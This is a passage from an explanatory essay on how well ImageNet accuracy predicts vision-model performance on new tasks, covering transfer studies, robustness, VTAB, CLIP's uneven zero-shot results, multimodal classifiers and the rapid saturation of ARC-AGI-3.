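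This formula is exact for a different rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, as long as there are no ties. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The two shares add up to one, so the share in opposite orders is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\tau)$. Spearman's $\rho$, which Stevens used, depends on how far each model moves between the rankings:

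$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$ and $n$ is the number of models. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ImageNet and 2, 1, 4, 3 on another task. Each moves by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$, and Stevens's formula gives 20%. But two of the six pairs are in opposite orders, which is 33%.

If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.29 and a mis-ranking rate of about 36%, while a Spearman correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a mis-ranking rate of about 31%. Real scores don't follow that distribution exactly, but the published percentages are probably too low. Correcting them makes ImageNet look like a worse guide, although many of the mis-ranked pairs will be models with nearly equal scores, where a wrong choice matters little.

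### Training data can outweigh ImageNet accuracy

Results for individual models show more directly what ImageNet accuracy does not measure. BioCLIP 2 is a CLIP-style model trained on pictures of living things. The table compares it with four general-purpose models, using the features that Stevens tested.

| Model | ImageNet | BioBench average | Plant specimens | Animal behaviour in web videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
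| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 68.8 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 46.4 |

DINOv2 and AIMv2 have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by almost five points on BioBench. BioCLIP 2 is the weakest of the five models on ImageNet and the best at naming plant specimens, but it is far behind on animal behaviour. A model's training evidently helps more with some biological tasks than with others. SigLIP 2 has both the highest ImageNet accuracy and the highest BioBench average, so ImageNet accuracy still gives some indication of performance on these tasks.

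*Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026), from University College London, attributes such uneven gains to a mismatch between what a model learns to do in pretraining and what the later task requires. The experiments used two pretrained models and five prostate MRI tasks. Performance improved more, and training converged faster, when fine-tuning changed the distribution of a model's features less. This fits the explanation, but developers can't use this measure of mismatch to choose a model in advance because it requires fine-tuning the model first.

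### Training architectures from scratch

Training several architectures from scratch on a new dataset makes it possible to compare them without the influence of earlier training data. When Kornblith and colleagues did this on a range of datasets, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new datasets was 0.55, much lower than with pretrained features. The correlation was 0.86 for the larger datasets, but only 0.29 and not significant for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images.

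In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a harder test on a large dataset. They built the dataset, also called ImageNot, to match the usual ImageNet training set in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but to differ from it in most other ways. They chose nouns that do not belong to any ImageNet class, such as "cleats" and "batter". They took the images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images, and assigned them to classes by caption, much as Shirali and Hardt had done for LAIONet. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

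Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures on ImageNot, from AlexNet to transformers and modern convolutional networks. A researcher who knows the expected ranking might keep tuning a network that ranks too low until it reaches its usual position. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same number of tuning runs and fixed the range of settings in advance. They widened the range only if a network failed to train at all, and then they widened it for all nine.

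The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets (60/40 = 1.50 and 85/57 = 1.49). Across all nine architectures, the improvements relative to AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers could have recognised the same advances if the field had been organised around ImageNot.

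The nine architectures span about a decade of progress, and large differences are easier to reproduce than small ones. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, the general order held, but the error bars of most of the best networks overlapped. The experiment also doesn't separate an architecture from its training recipe, so part of what carried over may be the recipe. Salaudeen and Hardt started from the settings that had worked on ImageNet, and the newer networks' settings include longer training and several ways of mixing or distorting images that AlexNet's lack.

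In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) obtained much less stable rankings. They randomly generated 500 convolutional networks that varied in depth and width but needed nearly the same amount of computation. They trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, using the same simple recipe throughout.

| Dataset | Classes | Relation with ImageNet error |
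|---|---|---|
| Insect species | 291 | Strong positive |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Medium positive |
| Coral reef images | 9 | Medium positive |
| Skin lesions | 7 | Medium positive |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Slightly negative |
| Natural scenes | 6 | Strong negative |
| Power lines | 2 | Strong negative |

ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to accuracy on the concrete task because nearly every network made almost no errors on it. On the power line and natural scene tasks, some of the networks that did best on ImageNet were among the least accurate.

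Tuggener and colleagues suspected that the number of classes mattered, and tested this by removing classes from ImageNet. The ranking of the 500 networks hardly changed when they kept 100 random classes, but with two classes it was practically unrelated to the original. A control experiment separated this effect from that of having fewer images. When they compared each dataset with the version of ImageNet closest to it in number of classes, the average correlation was 2.5 times as high. So an architecture that is good at separating a thousand classes may have no advantage at separating two.

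Differences between the two studies help to reconcile their results. ImageNot has new classes and noisy labels, but it has the same number of classes as ImageNet, a thousand, is the same size, and also uses web pictures of things with names. The ImageNot study compared well-known designs with large differences in accuracy. Tuggener and colleagues changed the number of classes and the type of image, and compared random designs that needed similar amounts of computation. A developer can therefore expect a major advance on ImageNet to carry over to other large datasets with many classes, but should not expect a small difference between two designs to hold on a small dataset with few classes.

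### Why ImageNot and BioBench can both be right

ImageNot seems to support ImageNet as a guide and BioBench seems to undermine it, but they hold different things constant. ImageNot trains every architecture on the same million images, so differences between networks cannot come from the training data. BioBench uses models that were each pretrained on their own data, and trains only a simple classifier on the ecology images.

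CLIP and BioCLIP 2, two of the BioBench models in the table above, both use ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. CLIP scores 3.9 points higher on ImageNet, but BioCLIP 2 scores 5 points higher on BioBench and 19.5 points higher on plant specimens, even though CLIP had the advantage of larger input images. Their shared architecture can't explain this reversal. An experiment like ImageNot would not produce the reversal, because it would train that architecture only once on each dataset.

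Salaudeen and Hardt found a similar limit when they pretrained each architecture on either ImageNet or their own dataset, ImageNot, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the pretraining dataset correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.95 for ImageNet and 0.83 for ImageNot. Architectures also rank almost the same on the two datasets. But when they trained only a linear probe, pretraining on ImageNet gave notably better features than pretraining on ImageNot, which they attribute to ImageNot's noisy labels.

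Most people who apply a vision model to a practical task start with a trained model and a modest number of labelled images. BioBench and the six practical datasets are closer to their situation than ImageNot is. ImageNot is more relevant to someone designing a network to train on a large new collection of images.

### Whether robustness carries over

A developer might choose a model for its robustness to damaged images and then adapt it to another task. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether such models stay robust after being adapted. They used three tasks: object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it; semantic segmentation, in which it assigns a class to every pixel; and ordinary classification on CIFAR-10.

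They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two that had learned from distorted ImageNet pictures. One had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the combination that did well on ImageNet-R, and the other with ANT, which adds noise chosen to be difficult for the network. The fourth model was Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size without any special robustness training. To test the adapted models, Yamada and Otani applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the images of the new task and measured the relative drop:

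$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance on corrupted images}}{\text{performance on clean images}}$$

They first kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the parts of the system that produce boxes or pixel labels. The table gives their results for noise and the plain average across noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

| Pretrained model | Detection, noise | Detection, average | Segmentation, noise | Segmentation, average |
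|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36% | 30% | 49% | 30% |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 22% | 24% | 18% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 16% | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| Swin-T | 18% | 21% | 14% | 17% |

With fixed features, robustness clearly carries over to both tasks. This is plausible, since noise that hardly changes a network's features can't do much harm to a model that uses them. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports a related result for single images in newer models. The less altering an image changes its features, the better classifiers and depth estimators built on those features perform on the altered versions.

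Developers usually fine-tune the whole network because doing so improves performance on clean images. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned whole networks, the two specially trained ResNets kept some of their advantage over the ordinary one in detection and segmentation, but Swin-T had the smallest performance drop in both. On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappeared, and the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the four models. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a network learned from distorted images, just as it removed much of CLIP's effective robustness.

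Yamada and Otani attribute Swin-T's result to its architecture, which fine-tuning can't change. They acknowledge that they compared only two kinds of architecture. Swin's designers made it specifically for tasks such as detection and segmentation, and developers train transformers and ResNets with different recipes. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out other explanations.

The relative drop has the same weakness as the simple accuracy drop discussed earlier, because a model can improve it by getting worse on clean images. Yamada and Otani's figures include an example. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME, another method of distorting training images, either on ordinary images or on images distorted in the same way.

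| Task | Images used for fine-tuning | Score on clean images | Score on corrupted images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ordinary | 36.4 | 28.3 | 22.3% |
| Detection | Distorted | 31.5 | 24.8 | 21.2% |
| Segmentation | Ordinary | 40.6 | 28.6 | 29.7% |
| Segmentation | Distorted | 40.9 | 30.6 | 25.3% |

Training on distorted images improved segmentation on every measure. In detection, it slightly reduced the relative drop in performance from clean to corrupted images, but the system did worse on both, so the smaller drop is not a reason to prefer it. Yamada and Otani had not adjusted the distortions for detection, and more careful tuning might avoid the loss.

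The same caution applies to their results for adversarially trained networks. Among four such ResNet-50s, the one trained with the smallest changes to its images was the most robust on ImageNet-C but had the largest relative drop in detection and segmentation. The other three, trained with larger changes, had smaller drops but also did worse on clean images.

All of these results concern artificial damage. Yamada and Otani chose this kind of damage because the same noise or blur can be added to any picture, whereas test sets such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-R consist of pictures of ImageNet's classes. Their experiments therefore don't test whether a model that handles new photographs or drawings well on ImageNet would also do so in detection or segmentation.

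## How models are tested on unseen tasks, and what the tests found

A good score on skin lesions or plankton is a result on a new task only if the developers didn't use that task while developing the model. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, VTAB, that makes part of this condition a rule by forbidding pretraining on any of its 19 tasks. VTAB gives the pretrained model 1,000 labelled examples of each task.

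### Nineteen tasks with a thousand examples each

VTAB estimates how well a learning method would do on a task drawn at random from all the tasks that people can solve by sight alone. Write $p(t)$ for the probability of drawing task $t$, and $a_t(m, n)$ for the average test accuracy that method $m$ reaches on that task after learning from $n$ labelled examples. The score is

$$S_n(m) = \sum_{t} p(t)\, a_t(m, n)$$

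This has the same form as the expected accuracy of a single classifier, with tasks in place of images. But an ordinary test set contains thousands of randomly drawn images, while VTAB contains 19 tasks that Zhai and colleagues picked by hand. The usual formula for sampling error therefore doesn't show how a model would do on a twentieth task.

The tasks fall into three groups. Natural tasks use ordinary photographs of things such as pets, flowers, textures and house numbers. Specialised tasks use images taken with special equipment, and include classifying land use from satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue and grading diabetic eye disease. Structured tasks, most of which use computer-generated images, test whether a model can work out the layout of a scene, such as the number of objects, the distance to the nearest one or the camera angle. To use one procedure throughout, Zhai and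 colleagues turned every task into classification, so a model judges distance by choosing among a few ranges.

VTAB bans pretraining on any images from its 19 tasks, even unlabelled ones. Zhai and colleagues wanted to limit what they call meta-overfitting, in which methods adapt to a fixed set of tasks instead of to new tasks in general. The ban only partly prevents this, because developers can still choose between pretraining methods by their VTAB scores. VTAB also allows pretraining data from any other source, so web images can introduce domain contamination.

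Zhai and colleagues compared 18 methods on networks of about the same size. They tuned the best few more thoroughly, and averaging those results within each group gives the following accuracies:

| Group | Tasks | No pretraining | Pretrained on ImageNet labels | ImageNet labels and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | 49.3% | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Specialised | 4 | 75.4% | 84.3% | 83.9% |
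| Structured | 8 | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.5% |

ImageNet pretraining added 22 points on the natural tasks but only 5 on the structured ones. On one structured task, judging camera height in pictures of toys, the pretrained network got 57.8% and the network without pretraining got 79.1%, probably because ImageNet training rewards a network for giving the same answer from every angle, which teaches it to ignore the angle. The last column is for a network that also learned to recognise how far a picture had been turned. It counted objects with 96.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the network trained on labels alone.

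The ranking of methods hardly changed when Zhai and colleagues combined the 19 scores in seven other ways. It depends more on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) tested 32 models on VTAB, compared the full ranking with rankings from one or two of the task groups, and concluded that a single score can be a poor way to choose the best model. A hospital choosing a model should look at the medical tasks rather than the average.

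### Examples, features or names

VTAB allows any way of adapting a model, and the choice affects the scores. The network pretrained on ImageNet labels averaged 65.6% across the 19 tasks with fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear probe. The ranking of pretraining methods changed too. When Zhai and colleagues used probes, features from one image generator beat two networks that had learned without labels, but they lost clearly after fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a probe is a poor guide to how many examples a model needs to learn a task. CLIP's developers preferred probes because fine-tuning can hide weak features. Each group's preference suits what it wanted to measure, since a probe measures what the features already make easy and fine-tuning measures what the whole network can quickly learn.

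| Protocol | What it needs | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Class names, no training | Weak features, or names that don't convey the task |
| Few-shot training | A small, fixed number of labelled examples | Weak features, too few examples or a poor way of learning from them |
| Linear probe on the full training set | Many labelled examples, training of one layer | Features that lack the distinction or hold it in an unusable form |

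Zero-shot classification takes the least compute, because the text network has to process the class names only once. Probes are still practical to run in large numbers. CLIP's developers ran them on 66 models and 27 datasets, a total of 1,782 combinations, and judged that a fair comparison using fine-tuning would have required far more tuning for each model.

A zero-shot comparison leaves out any model that cannot use class names, and its results depend on the quality of those names. Many datasets store classes as numbers, with names added as an afterthought. The released versions of a flower dataset and a traffic-sign dataset seemed to have no names. *Beyond Templates* (2026) uses 12 collections of satellite and aerial images to study the effect of wording, with language models writing four descriptions of each class.

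"Zero-shot" also doesn't guarantee that a task is new. CLIP's developers acknowledged repeatedly checking its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled images, while building it. They called their 27 datasets "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development. Some later work uses the term more strictly. For example, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) lists each benchmark's release date and possible overlap with training data, and distinguishes strict zero-shot evaluation from merely running a model without adapting it.

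Few-shot training allows a direct comparison of models with and without a text network, but one or two examples can leave the task unclear. A picture labelled "boxer" might also contain a sofa, a child and a garden, and the label could refer to any of them. On average, CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses the class names instead of examples, was as accurate as a linear classifier trained on the same features with four examples per class. The number of examples the linear classifier needed to match it ranged from less than one per class to an estimated 184, depending on the dataset. On flowers and satellite images, the linear classifier was more accurate than the zero-shot classifier with a single example per class.

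CLIP's developers asked five people to sort photographs of pets into 37 breeds. Their average accuracy was 54% without any examples and 76% with one example of each breed, and nearly all the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about. One example per class helped these people, but a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with one example per class typically does worse than the zero-shot classifier. The low score comes from the learning procedure rather than the features, because the procedure starts from scratch and doesn't use what CLIP has already learned about the class names.

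Newer multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, can take examples in the prompt. *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with publicly available weights and found that those trained to follow instructions did well without examples, while adding examples helped little and sometimes made their results worse.

Testing the same model under two protocols helps to locate the source of a failure. On most datasets, zero-shot CLIP was 10 to 25 points less accurate than a linear classifier trained on its features with all the labelled data. Better class names or a few examples might close that gap. On counting and tumour detection, accuracy was low even with the full training set, so better class names alone would not have been enough.

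### CLIP's uneven results

In 2021, zero-shot CLIP beat a supervised linear classifier on ResNet-50 features on 16 of 27 datasets, even though it used none of the labelled images in each dataset's training set and the supervised classifier was trained on all of them. But ResNet-50 was an old network by then, and the classifier using its features scored well below the best available results on most of the datasets.

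CLIP was more than 20 points ahead on car models and food, and more than 10 points behind on flowers and aircraft. It also led by 14.5 points on one dataset of human actions and by 7.7 on another. Its developers suggested that it did better on actions because captions contain verbs, whereas ImageNet's classes are all nouns.

CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car, and on the last task its accuracy could be close to chance. Hardly anyone can find a tumour in a tissue slide without training, so CLIP's developers doubted that testing this task zero-shot was meaningful. The failures at counting objects and reading traffic signs are clearer weaknesses, because people can do both without special training.

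CLIP classified 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, a lower accuracy than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Such images were almost absent from its training data. CLIP's developers inferred that it had not solved the problem of neural networks failing on unfamiliar images. Its training data were so varied that most test images were familiar, but the developers called it naive to hope that the data would cover every kind of image.

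The inference fits the later finding that CLIP does much worse on drawings when its training data contain none. The comparison with logistic regression is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that classifier had trained on 60,000 labelled MNIST digits. Its success shows that the digits are easy to tell apart, but CLIP had still learned something about them, since it scored well above the 10% expected from guessing.

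MNIST also mainly tests CLIP on unfamiliar images, since CLIP had plenty of practice with printed digits. Judging the distance to a car is closer to a test of an unfamiliar task, because street scenes are common on the web but few captions mention how far away a car is. CLIP could therefore have seen many similar pictures in training without learning the task.

### The same tasks in later CLIP models

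The smaller CLIP models scored even lower than the best one. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) lists results for one of them, ViT-B/32, before and after further training with CLIP's usual method on 12 million captioned web images.

| Task | Guessing | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in rendered scenes | 12.5% | 20.8% | 19.9% |
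| Judging distance in rendered scenes | 17% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Judging the distance to the nearest car | 25% | 31.6% | 15.0% |
| Classifying satellite images | 10% | 43.0% | 50.8% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 10% | 69.6% | 59.2% |

Training on more captioned pictures helped the model with satellite images but not with counting or distance, and the model got worse at reading digits. A model can score below chance, as happened on the nearest-car task, when it often gives one answer that is rarely correct in the test set.

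Newly trained models show the same pattern. Three CLIP baselines in *SuperCLIP* (2025) scored between 50% and 54% on tumour detection, where guessing gets 50%, and between 16% and 19% on estimating distance in rendered scenes. They classified between 44% and 56% of handwritten digits correctly. These baselines serve as comparisons for a new training method and are not the strongest encoders available. SigLIP 2, one of the stronger ones, had the best BioBench average among the models compared earlier, but it used a linear probe trained on labelled ecology images, so the result is not evidence that it could do such tasks from class names.

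### How the answer options change the score

A multimodal model answers in words, so a tester must decide which answers to offer and how to match the model's reply to a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter on ImageNet in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. ImageNet is not a new task for any of these models, but testers face the same choices on new tasks.

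They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the same 625 photographs with different lists of options:

| Options | Accuracy on the original labels |
|---|---|
| The correct class and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The correct class and three that are easy to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

Lucky guesses explain little of this. If a model guesses at random among $k$ options whenever it doesn't know the answer, an accuracy of $a$ corresponds to a share of known answers of

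$$\frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

That gives 99.5%, 87.5% and 74.7% for the three rows. The test gets easier mainly because most of the wrong answers a model might give are not among the options. A model that cannot tell a beagle from a basset will still choose "beagle" over "fire truck", "teapot" and "volcano".

A wrong label can even go unnoticed when the other options are easy to rule out. On 36 of the 625 photographs, new annotators identified a different object from the one named in the official label. GPT-4o still nearly always chose the official label when the other three options were random, presumably because those options fitted the photograph even worse.

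When the prompt lists all 1,000 classes, models sometimes reply with a class that is not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did so on 27% of the images, Qwen3-VL on 11% and GPT-4o on 5%. Earlier studies counted these replies as errors, which made some failures to follow the format look like poor vision. Kisel and colleagues instead matched each reply to the listed class with the most similar text features, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 9 points and GPT-4o's by 1.

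They also relabelled the validation images of 625 classes, accepting any class that was present in the picture.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | Image and text encoder | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3 | Image encoder, compared with ImageNet training images | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

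The new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from almost 14 points to less than 8. Under the original labels, a model trained on ImageNet benefits from having learned how the dataset was labelled, including some of the mistakes, while other models are marked wrong for disagreeing. The new scores are slightly too high for every model, because any answer counts as correct on the 4% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. The relabelled classes also leave out most of the wild animals that are hard to tell apart. Subject to those limits, dedicated vision models were still the better ImageNet classifiers. The comparison dates from March 2026 and does not include GPT-5, which Kisel and colleagues could not test reliably because of technical problems.

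### Objects that training data rarely contain

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that web data are less likely to cover. For *Roboflow100-VL*, they collected 100 object-detection datasets from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share datasets they have made for practical problems. The datasets have 564 classes in all and include X-rays, thermal images, and pictures of factory defects and volleyball games. The team left out datasets of common objects and favoured classes whose names explain little. For instance, "DIP" and "MCP" are finger joints, and a "block" in volleyball is an attempt to stop the ball at the net.

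The measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores well if it finds every object, draws its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms.

| Model and the help it got | Medical | Industrial | Plants and animals | All 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, class names | 1.6 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, class names | 3.5 | 9.7 | 22.4 | 13.3 |
| GroundingDINO, class names | 2.1 | 10.3 | 28.2 | 15.7 |
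| GroundingDINO, fine-tuned on 10 examples per class | 17.9 | 37.5 | 40.8 | 33.3 |

GroundingDINO, a detector that takes class names as text, scored 49.2 without training examples on an older collection of 13 datasets from the same website. Small detectors trained on the full training sets reached about 56 on the 100 datasets, so most of the tasks are learnable.

Fine-tuning on ten examples per class more than doubled GroundingDINO's overall score and raised its medical score from 2.1 to 17.9. A zero-shot score near zero therefore doesn't mean that a model's features are useless for X-rays. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team reached a medical score of 42.8, compared with 23.3 for fine-tuned GroundingDINO on the same datasets. The skill of the people adapting a model evidently has a large effect on how well it does on a new task from ten examples.

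Examples in the prompt helped much less than fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.2 with written instructions and example pictures, less than with class names alone. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that training has made these models dependent on a rigid prompt format for detection. The multimodal models' scores may also understate how well they detect objects, because the metric gives credit for attaching a confidence to each box, which these models don't do. Another comparison in the same paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 5.6 instead of 13.3, so the figures are somewhat uncertain.

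The choice of prompt also affected scores here. On the 13 older datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 when the prompt named only the classes present in each picture, and 33.7 when it named every class in the dataset. The first prompt gives away part of the answer because it rules out absent classes, such as forklifts, that the model might otherwise report by mistake.

The way the team chose the 100 datasets suggests that they are unfamiliar to the models, but the team did not search any model's training data to check. The datasets are public, so later models may have trained on them. Even so, progress on COCO, the standard detection benchmark, did not carry over to them. The small detector YOLOv11s scored 46.9 on COCO and YOLOv8s scored 45.0, but both scored 56.2 on the new datasets after full training.

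### How quickly a new test wears out

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test built on new tasks can stop being useful. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of reasoning, released it in March 2026. It uses interactive puzzles rather than image classification. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hand-made, turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to find out by trial what the actions do and how to win. At launch, frontier models scored below 1%.

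A player's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public, each of whom had one attempt at a game they had never seen. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. People finished about 43% of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. The scale originally compared players with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize later switched to the median person among those who finished the level and changed the cap on each level's score. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a point.

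| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, less than eight months after the launch. Several other models score nearly as high, including Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

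The two setups differ in what information they keep for the model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. This difference can affect scores more than the amount of reasoning does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with extra reasoning switched off, and 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum.

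Developers and testers had already argued about this in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got a much better result for GPT-5.6 Sol by using its newest interface and two more settings. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

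The rise from the launch score to 100% in November therefore reflects both better models and a more generous setup. In the standard setup, which gives a cleaner comparison, the best score still rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

ARC Prize scores models on games it does not publish, which protects against memorised solutions. But developers can practise the format on the 25 public games, and the foundation had received almost a million results from them by the time it revised the scoring. So a hidden game in November was a new example of a kind of task developers knew well. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

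The test still separates weaker models from stronger ones. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, even though both solved more than half of the puzzles in the previous version, ARC-AGI-2.

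## The argument for testing on new tasks, premise by premise

The case for testing models on new tasks has four premises:

1. A test score supports claims only about images drawn in the same way as the test images.
2. Modest changes in how people collect images can lower accuracy sharply.
3. Test sets with new images and old classes are only a partial remedy, because the training data may cover such images and because the model still answers the same question.
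4. Performance on one task does not settle performance on another.

The conclusion is that a claim of general visual ability needs tests on tasks that the developers kept out of the model's development.

### Which premises reach tasks

The first premise is right about what sampling statistics can justify, but other evidence can support conclusions beyond the distribution on which a score was measured. For example, researchers can use the linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy to predict one from the other. The premise therefore holds only with the qualification "without further evidence".

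The second premise still holds after the correction to its best-known example, ImageNetV2. Noise in the matching explains most of the accuracy drop on that dataset, but changing only the rule for selecting images still moved accuracy by about 14 points.

Both premises concern images, so they support testing a breed classifier on new kinds of images, such as sketches, infrared pictures and photos of dogs in raincoats, but not yet on a new task, such as telling whether a dog is sitting.

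Contamination, the first half of premise 3, isn't a reason to choose new tasks over new images either. Web data can cover tasks as well as images, since many captions under pet photographs name the breed. A tester worried about contamination needs something unfamiliar, and an unusual kind of image would do just as well. The second half, that the model always answers the same question, matters only if success on one question predicts success on others poorly. The case for new tasks over new images therefore depends entirely on premise 4.

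The evidence for premise 4 is good for trained models, since ImageNet accuracy explained only about a third of the variation in scores on BioBench's ecology tasks. The evidence is weaker for architectures, since well-known architectures kept their ranking when Salaudeen and Hardt retrained them on ImageNot.

Even with premise 4, the argument gives no reason to keep the tasks out of development. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) supplies one. It distinguishes the ability to handle situations that are new to the system from the ability to handle those that are new to both the system and its developers. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. But its developer knew the type of puzzle and had worked out how to solve it, so the program's success mostly reflected the developer's intelligence. Large amounts of training data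 can have a similar effect, producing high skill at a known task without much ability to learn others. Chollet adds that a longer list of tasks doesn't solve this if developers know the list and can practise for it.

Premise 4 also creates a problem for the conclusion. If performance on one task doesn't determine performance on another, a good score on plankton doesn't determine how a model will do on X-rays. We can learn much about a model's performance on other individual tasks from a few new ones only if performance on different tasks is related. But if it were related too closely, testing on ImageNet alone would be enough.

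### Three inferences from one score

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a more exact way to describe the steps from a score to a broad claim. They use a version of validity theory in which validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. With $M(F)$ for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion, the general form is

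$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Stronger conclusions require more assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence. Going from an ImageNet score to a claim about image classification in general takes three inferences.

| Inference | Conclusion | What is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on more images from the same distribution | Test data independent of the model, random sampling, enough images |
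| Extrapolation | The model would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Similar performance across related tasks and image sources, and scores that are informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | The model is this good at the task as people understand it | A benchmark that captures the essentials of the task, images that represent the classes, and a metric that reflects success |

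Extrapolation rests mainly on experiments, which both shifted test sets and new tasks can provide, while conceptualisation rests mainly on arguments about what the task is. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with top-5 error. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full credit if its five guesses are that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. It gets no credit if it guesses two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture shows the dog sitting in a street. More photographs would not correct this, because the problem is what the metric counts as a right answer.

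They conclude that ImageNet scores extrapolate poorly but rankings extrapolate much better, and they consider rankings sufficient for tracking engineering progress. Their evidence for rankings comes largely from LAIONet, ImageNot and the 12 web datasets of Kornblith and colleagues. Results on the six practical datasets and BioBench are less favourable, so the conclusion is better supported for comparing network designs than for choosing a downloaded model to read retinal scans.

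*Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* makes the related complaint that researchers have paid too little attention to how datasets relate to the tasks they represent.

### Earlier versions of the proposal

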